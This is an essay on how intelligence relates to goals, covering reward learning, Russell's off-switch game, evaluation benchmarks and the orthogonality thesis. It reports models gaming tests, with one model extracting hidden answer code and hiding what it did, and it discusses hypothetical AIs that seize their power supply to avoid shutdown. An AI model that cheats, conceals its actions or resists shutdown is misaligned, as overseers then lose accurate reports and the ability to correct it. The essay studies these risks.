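Heylighen's argument counts against exact maximisation by exhaustive search, but leaves open whether an approximate utility function could be good enough. Chess programs beat the best human players by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are. Heylighen accepts that such rules of thumb avoid the combinatorial explosion, though he thinks they rarely transfer from one kind of problem to another. He also says that language models avoid it by going directly to plausible next words.

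Heylighen argues more persuasively that most human values are implicit, so people can't write them down even when they apply them every day. Faster computers would not remove this limit on self-knowledge. Approximation also brings back Goodhart's law, because a machine that looks for the highest estimated value will tend to find options that the estimate overrates. Heylighen thinks organisms cope by using many partly independent checks, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry, so an extreme option that satisfies one check will often fail another.

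### Learning the function from data

Since people can't write the function, engineers often fit one to examples. Usually, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a neural network learns a score that predicts their choices, and the engineers train the model to get high scores.

Learning a reward function solves the problem of writing one by hand. For a biology tutor, a programmer could base the reward on what the tutor observes, but camera footage doesn't show whether a student understands. The programmer could instead base it on the tutor's internal model of the student, but may not be able to read that model, and the model may change as the tutor learns. A learned function can handle concepts with vague boundaries, and new examples can correct it.

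Its weakness is that training rewards the model for finding the function's mistakes. If people favour explanations that seem clear, the tutor may learn to make students feel that they understand. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this effect in 2022, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its scores, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large reward model's score tended to rise and then fall, much as the true value did in the student's table.

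Some alignment researchers expect such errors to be self-limiting, because a machine that exploits them will do something nonsensical instead of pursuing a coherent alien goal. That may be true of extreme errors, but it is less reassuring when a tutoring system leaves its students happy and ignorant, because its behaviour doesn't look nonsensical.

Open-ended goals are also hard to specify with examples, because the examples come from judgements people have already made. A novelist's choices between drafts in January contain little information about a standard she will discover next spring, so she would have to keep supplying new examples as her taste changed.

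### Keeping the machine uncertain

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. It should treat what people do, including any attempt to switch it off, as evidence of those preferences. He and his colleagues had earlier analysed the switch-off case as a game between a person and a robot.

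Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot first asks the person, who always knows which plans are good, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 6. It therefore has a reason to ask and to accept the answer.

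The advantage of asking depends on the person's judgement. If she is wrong with probability $e$ whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth $6-10e$, which beats acting only if $e$ is below 40%. The advantage also depends on the robot's doubt. Suppose the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the plan is good, while she is wrong 1% of the time. Acting is now worth about 9.98 and asking about 9.89, so the robot goes ahead without asking. If its confidence is mistaken, she has lost the protection that its uncertainty was supposed to provide.

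Another limit is that the robot treats a person's preferences as already formed. This works for someone who knows whether she wants coffee, but a student who does not yet care about ants has no hidden preference between two projects on ants. If the robot keeps asking her which she prefers, it might push her to form a preference too early. The robot could instead be uncertain about how her preferences will develop, but its suggestions would influence them, so it would need a standard for which influences are acceptable.

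### Goals stated in ordinary language

A person can now tell a language model, "Help me understand biology." This request keeps much of what the exam left out of the goal, and the model can interpret it using a vast amount of human writing. The model can ask what she already knows, and she can change the goal partway through by saying so. Heylighen, who denies that a language model's intelligence is separate from its values, thinks a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in ordinary practice makes that a plausible next step.

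This approach suits open-ended goals, but its vague words provide no test of success. If developers turn them into a training score, that score is again a proxy. Marklund and colleagues apply their result to rewards derived from a constitution, a written set of principles for a model's behaviour. A model may also understand an instruction and still do something else. Heylighen himself expects that a language model forced to maximise one strict measure would look for loopholes.

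Tests of current models provide evidence of this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it also tried to hide what it had done.

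The measured time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR could not tell from the score alone whether the model had done the task in a given attempt, so it had to decide what counted as doing it.

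CheatBench, a newer benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take such shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. The rates probably depend on which opportunities the test offers, but the spread suggests that capability does not make cheating unavoidable. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark and led *Utility Engineering*, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. He has also seen cruder substitutions in freelance work, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

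Cheating is easiest to identify when a task has clear rules. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that goals in real workplaces may change during a project and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

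METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models continued to improve quickly but remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One possible reason is that developers can use automatic checks to train models on code and mathematics, but nobody has such a check for whether an evaluation is worth running.

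## Definitions of intelligence that do not start from a given goal

Someone designing a new test for AI has to decide what is worth finding out before there is a problem to solve. The Legg-Hutter measure does not count such decisions, because the rewards in each environment define the problem in advance. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that this makes the measure much less general than it sounds. Setting a goal defines a problem, and in their view general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms the problem.

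They also object that the measure assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, an environment whose possible behaviors are fixed from the start, and an agent that already has general abilities. The measure also fits badly when two agents meet without knowing each other's goals and those goals take shape as they interact. Two musicians improvising together might be an example, since neither could have said beforehand what they were trying to play.

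### A goal that contains every goal

The Legg-Hutter measure covers every computable environment by giving each one a weight. Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to try to save the definition by giving the agent a "universal goal" that covers every goal in the same way, because whatever the agent does to serve one part of that goal will harm another part.

A simple case shows what they have in mind. Let $x$ be the amount of fish in a bay, on a scale from 0 to 1. One goal is to fill the bay with fish and has utility $x$. The opposite goal is to empty it and has utility $1-x$. If the two goals have equal weight, the combined utility is

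$$\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12,$$

so nothing the agent does makes any difference. The same thing happens with any collection of goals in which every goal has an opposite of equal weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the combined utility is $0.4+0.2x$, and the agent should simply add fish. But that is an ordinary goal, and whoever picked the weights picked the goal.

This is a good argument against an agent that pursues every goal at once, but it is less effective against the Legg-Hutter measure, which doesn't require an agent to do that. The rewards indicate which goal applies in each environment, so the same agent can fill the bay in one and empty it in another. Goals also conflict less often than the argument implies. A woman who doesn't know whether her employer wants the bay stocked or cleared can learn to sail a boat, which will help either way. Weinbaum and Veitas are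 right if we take "universal" literally, because a complete list of goals would include the goal that nobody should ever learn to sail, but hardly anyone has goals like that.

Part of their point still holds, because an agent that gave every conceivable goal the same weight would have no reason to do anything. An agent therefore needs to favour some goals over others. Weinbaum and Veitas say that setting a goal gives an agent a perspective on its environment. They think an agent may acquire this perspective gradually, through a process that requires a kind of intelligence the standard definition leaves out.

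### Open-ended intelligence

The theory of open-ended intelligence defines intelligence as the process of becoming intelligent, whereas the usual definitions treat it as an ability. In this process, called sense-making, an agent, the things it distinguishes in the world and its goals all take shape together. The idea is modeled on cognitive development. An infant can't want the red cup rather than the blue one until she can tell a cup from the table and her own hand from the cup.

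Weinbaum and Veitas base this on the philosophy of Gilles Deleuze. Some philosophers start with a mind and ask how it makes sense of its experience, while others start with experience and ask how it produces a mind. Deleuze asks how both could arise, without starting from either. Following him, Weinbaum and Veitas describe a network of many interacting parts that organises itself into agents, with no goal set beforehand.

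This seems a fair description of how the novelist arrived at her book, but it is very imprecise. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly", and that an idea becomes harder to formalise as one gives up assumptions. Their definition gives no way to tell which of two infants, or two programs, has more open-ended intelligence. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness at least gives a test once someone has chosen an observer.

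Self-organisation is also common in nature. A whirlpool forms a boundary with the water around it and keeps its shape for a while, but few people would call it intelligent. To explain why an infant's development is different, one would probably say that she comes to understand more or cope with more situations. Either answer relies on a standard of success, which the definition was meant to avoid.

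### Adapting and surviving

The AI researcher Pei Wang includes goals in his definition of intelligence but does not require that they be achieved. He defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen explains that Wang cares more about the effort than the outcome, and that adapting can include changing the environment to suit oneself. A doctor in a field hospital who treats an unfamiliar disease with the few drugs she has may lose the patient and still have acted intelligently. AIXI does not have this problem because its computing power is unlimited.

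Wang's definition is popular among specialists. In a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with it, more than for any of the other eight definitions. But the definition is harder to turn into a test. Chen suggests measuring how far a skill extends, for example by checking whether a system that learned to recognise faces in Japan also recognises them in Kenya. This measures the outcome, while Wang's definition concerns how well the system used what it had. To judge that, an examiner would need some idea of the best use.

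Chen mainly objects that adaptation covers too much. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing, but neither seems intelligent. This objection is weaker against Wang's wording than against adaptation in general, since a tardigrade survives the cold through its body chemistry rather than by processing information. Bacteria that sense food and swim towards it are harder to exclude on those grounds.

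*The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online book, describes a reasoning system called NARS that starts with goals that someone else gives it and derives further goals as means to these. It can't keep track of why it adopted each one, so a derived goal often outlasts the goal it came from, and may even interfere with it. Wang calls this goal alienation and considers it inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He uses it to explain why people play games and listen to music for their own sake. The student who gave up general biology for ants may be another example, if she first read about ants to pass an exam.

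Goal alienation explains how a system could develop goals nobody gave it, but not what would make one of these goals better than another, except that the system rewards goals that are promising and fit with its other goals. Wang says the value of anything depends on the system's goals, which come from its original goals and its experience, not from its intelligence.

Jobst Landgrebe, who works on AI, and the philosopher Barry Smith count an agent as intelligent only if it can cope with natural environments. They adopt the roboticist Rodney Brooks's definition, in which an intelligent agent can move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce. One could test a machine by leaving it outdoors and seeing how long it lasts, and ants would do well on the same test.

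Landgrebe and Smith argue that the Legg-Hutter formula can't describe even an ant's intelligence, partly because it treats the environment as static, whereas a predator follows its prey through surroundings that keep changing. This seems to misread the formula. An environment in the formula is a program that can respond to everything the agent does, so it can include prey that runs away.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no machine could ever pass their test, because nature consists of complex systems in which new elements and new kinds of interaction keep appearing, and nobody can model such systems exactly. But ants colonise houses without an exact model of them, so a machine may not need exact models either. Landgrebe and Smith used the same reasoning to conclude that machines could not learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones. That conclusion looks much less plausible now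 that, as Heylighen notes, people have long conversations with language models about practically any topic.

Their definition starts from a goal, survival and reproduction, although this goal comes from evolution instead of an engineer. It also produces some strange rankings, because a program that proved important theorems but could not cross a field would rank as less intelligent than an ant.

### Learning efficiently

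François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills. High skill alone is not enough, because developers can produce it with huge amounts of training data or by building in the necessary knowledge. Suppose two programs both learn to solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. If they began with the same relevant knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

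Chen objects that children learn many things faster than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Part of the answer is that a fair comparison has to allow for what each learner already knows, which is difficult to measure in people. Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. This seems to be the opposite of Chollet's view, since he counts experience against a learner because unlimited data can hide poor learning.

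Chen also objects that efficiency depends on how much skill someone decides is enough, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose Anna reaches 90% on a test after 10 hours of study and 95% after 40, while Ben reaches 90% after 15 hours and 95% after 20. Anna learns more efficiently if the target is 90%, but Ben does if it is 95%.

In ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in Chollet's series, the system plays small games it has not seen before, without instructions or a stated goal. It has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. This is closer to real life than a test that begins by stating the question.

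But each game still has a goal chosen by its designers. A player who ignored the levels and made wonderful patterns out of the coloured squares would get no credit. The test measures how well a system can discover someone else's goal, which is an important ability but different from forming its own. The coin game that Legg and Hutter described also requires a player to find out what earns a reward.

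The choice of tasks introduces another standard. Chollet argues that tests should measure human-like intelligence and compare machines with people. Chen finds this somewhat human-centred. Chollet's approach makes sense if people want machines that can learn what humans learn, but it does not provide a definition that applies equally to every possible mind.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, shares Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning but wants the measure to be objective. Even a lookup table can make accurate predictions if it has already seen every case, so he argues that intelligence should be measured by how quickly a system learns what lies behind its examples. He also argues that AIXI depends on the reference machine because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. Asking how intelligent a program is by itself therefore makes no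 more sense than asking how a mind would behave without a body.

Bennett therefore describes the mind as part of its environment, and tasks as inputs with correct and incorrect outputs. He favours the policy that rules out as little as possible among those that fit the examples seen. He claims that no other way of choosing a policy lets a system learn more from the same number of examples, if all tasks are equally likely.

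This is probably as neutral as a definition with tasks can be, but someone still has to decide which outputs are correct, and Bennett accepts that this choice is arbitrary. His result also assumes a fixed vocabulary for describing the environment. A different vocabulary produces a different list of tasks, so weighting tasks equally under one vocabulary may not match weighting them equally under another. The definition may therefore have a milder form of the problem with AIXI's reference machine.

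### Predicting and gaining

Chen's own definition builds on the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict. Suppose, for example, that a student who has just moved house expects the walk to school to take 30 minutes. After 20 minutes she is only halfway there, so she predicts that she will be late and starts to run. She compares her prediction with what happens, corrects it and acts on the correction. One can measure this ability fairly directly by asking people and machines to forecast the same events and checking which forecasts are right.

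Chen defines intelligence as a combination of predicting the future accurately and benefiting from those predictions. Accurate prediction alone isn't enough because someone can predict well without benefiting, like a man who forecasts the rain correctly every day but never takes an umbrella. An agent whose only goal was accurate prediction could also sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens.

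What counts as "gaining" still depends on goals. Getting wet is a loss for the man if he wants to stay dry but not if he likes walking in the rain. Chen criticises reward maximisation on similar grounds. If a person and a program play the same puzzle game, the program may play only for points while the person plays partly for fun, so their scores do not show who is better at getting what they want. Comparing their gains raises the same difficulty. Anyone who wanted a single score would also have to decide how to rank a better predictor against someone who gains more from worse predictions.

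### Aims that help with most goals

Another proposal tries to measure effectiveness without favouring any particular goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making staples would both benefit from energy, materials and accurate knowledge. Writers on AI risk call these convergent instrumental goals, because agents with many different final goals (things they want for their own sake) would have reason to pursue them. Under this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these instrumental goals.

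A tester could measure intelligence by placing agents in many environments and recording how much energy or control over their surroundings they acquire. AIXI's twin, which minimises reward, gets the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score. But the twin would also benefit from knowledge and resources, so this measure could rate it as just as capable as AIXI.

The measure still depends on what agents want. An impatient agent will neglect long-term investments, even if it reasons well. An agent that wants to be switched off as soon as possible will acquire almost nothing. A poet who turns down a well-paid job to finish a book would also score lower. But an agent that values energy for its own sake will outscore others, because it will keep collecting energy after they have started making paperclips.

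Counting "most goals" also requires a way to count goals. Money is useful for most goals of people in a modern city, but much less useful for the goals of monks or whales. Someone therefore has to choose a population of goals or a set of weights, as with the universal goal. The proposal is better suited to asking whether an AI could become powerful than to everyday judgements about who is clever.

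### Comparing the definitions

Chen's four criteria, which come from Carnap, offer a way to compare these definitions without asking which one is true. Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. His example was "fish", a word people once also used for whales. Zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. It departed from ordinary usage but was still recognisable.

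A definition should be similar enough to what people already mean, exact, fruitful and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail on similarity. A definition is fruitful if scientists can use the concept to state general laws. Since nobody can know this in advance, Chen checks whether researchers can test the definition at a reasonable cost, and whether doing well in the test goes with doing well in the real world. Simplicity matters least, and mainly for choosing between definitions that are otherwise about equally good.

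| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising reward | Weak, since it may favour greedy agents | Clear notation, but "reward" differs between people and machines | Good for comparing machines, poor for comparing them with people | Among the best |
| Adapting to the environment | Weak, since it includes very simple organisms and neglects planning | Can be high if tests track a range of tasks | Limited, since nobody can test every environment | Very good |
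| Learning efficiently | Poor, since children would outrank adults | Doubtful, since people and machines learn differently | Satisfactory | Poor, since it needs many assumptions |

Chen seems too hard on reward maximisation. He calls it greedy on the basis of an experiment in which children could eat a marshmallow at once or wait and get more. An examiner who looked only at the reward at each step would favour the child who ate it immediately. But the Legg-Hutter measure, which Chen discusses under adaptation, adds up rewards over time, so the child who waited would score higher. Chen replies that a good final result might be luck, which is true of one trial, but luck evens out over many trials.

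Chen also describes a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to earn more reward by washing them. Chen says this behavior does not match our idea of intelligence. To me the robot seems intelligent enough, but badly designed.

Open-ended intelligence does badly on these criteria because it is too vague to test. Chen would reject any definition with such a serious weakness, though the idea may still be useful for showing what the other definitions leave out. The requirement to survive in nature is fairly easy to test, but it ranks ants above theorem provers, which is far from the ordinary meaning of intelligence. Progress on widely useful aims could be measured exactly once someone had listed the aims, but a rich person with little intelligence might then score well.

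None of Carnap's criteria requires a definition to avoid goals, and exactness seems to favor including them, because an examiner who wants to rank two systems has to say what counts as doing better. Wang and Chollet have a more modest aim that does not conflict with exactness. They want not to reward a system merely for succeeding at a task that its designers prepared it for in detail.

### Whether any intelligence can have any goal

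The choice between definitions affects a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where an agent could be at almost any point. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. "Almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid.

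Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not share the motives that humans have as members of a social species, such as loyalty to a group or concern for reputation. This makes the orthogonality thesis plausible as a claim about which goals an AI could have, but it does not show which goals a real AI would probably have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who infer the second from the first exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

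Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and humans could not control it, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each.

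Bostrom defined superintelligence as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In his orthogonality thesis, however, Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to find good means to a given end, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. Instrumental intelligence could serve any goal. But people can also reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a machine that surpassed people in every domain would presumably be able to do the same.

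They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult who plays chess with a small child may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win.

Defenders of the argument could say that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. In a common story, a chess computer realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, so it takes control of the power supply. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer is already considering the world beyond the game, and they see no reason why it could not also ask whether winning at chess matters. They think that an intelligence broad enough to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals.

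Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but denies that it would usually change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for choosing between the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If keeping its goal would produce a billion paperclips and switching would produce none, it keeps its goal.

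There are exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promise to maintain $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch, but only because switching produces more paperclips. Häggström concludes that all the reasoning in these cases is instrumental, and he can't think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal.

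He also answers the objection that letting the machine think about power supplies but not about ethics is arbitrary. The machine can consider any thought that people can, but it may reject some as false. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer paperclips", the claim that killing people is bad, other things being equal, is false too.

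The machine might change its mind if "bad" has an objective meaning. Häggström says this would require that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them moves it to act. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not see that another goal was better, Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser.

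This familiar argument explains a change of goal by a larger goal that was there all along. It works for a machine that has a complete utility function from the start. Häggström extends it to people by suggesting that our flexibility about goals comes from confusion about what we really want. That may be true of someone who drifts from one career to another, but the novelist was not confused about a goal she already had. Many of her preferences did not exist until she had written part of the book. A machine with unfinished goals could likewise develop them by reflection, without discovering any moral truth or judging each change by how many paperclips it would produce.

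Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a general intelligence might do more than find means to a fixed end. But to defeat the argument for existential risk, they would have to show that a machine that reflected on its goals would reliably end up with goals that are safe for people. It could reflect and still keep a bad goal, or replace it with one that is equally bad.

Wang agrees that intelligence is morally neutral and that a system can start with any goals, but he expects its goals to drift as it learns. The orthogonality thesis could then be true even if few machines kept the goals they started with. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing a changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. A path could end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but every path ends at the true morality if Häggström's three conditions hold. There could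 also be a moderate number of end points, in which case designers would need to start a machine on a path that leads to a good one.

Heylighen disputes the thesis on different grounds, arguing that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice because an agent needs values to tell what is relevant. Animals mainly see dangers and opportunities, rather than first building a neutral picture of the world and then evaluating it. An agent without such a filter would have far too many possibilities to consider, and Heylighen argues from this that nobody could compute a complete utility function for an open world.

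He says that language models solve this problem by learning knowledge and values together from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably add "morally wrong", because that is how people usually complete it. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that forcing a model to maximise one quantity would make it less flexible and so less intelligent.

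The claim about relevance seems right, but it shows only that an agent needs some values, not that they must be human. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could focus on wire and ignore birdsong. Whether a narrow goal makes a system less capable is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how broad the task is.

Heylighen's claim about human writing is also too optimistic. He thinks the texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but crime novels and court reports contain many. A model that predicts text well must be able to continue a murderer's speech as well as a judge's. Heylighen himself says that developers must train models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. If a model's knowledge were inseparable from good values, it would not need this extra training.
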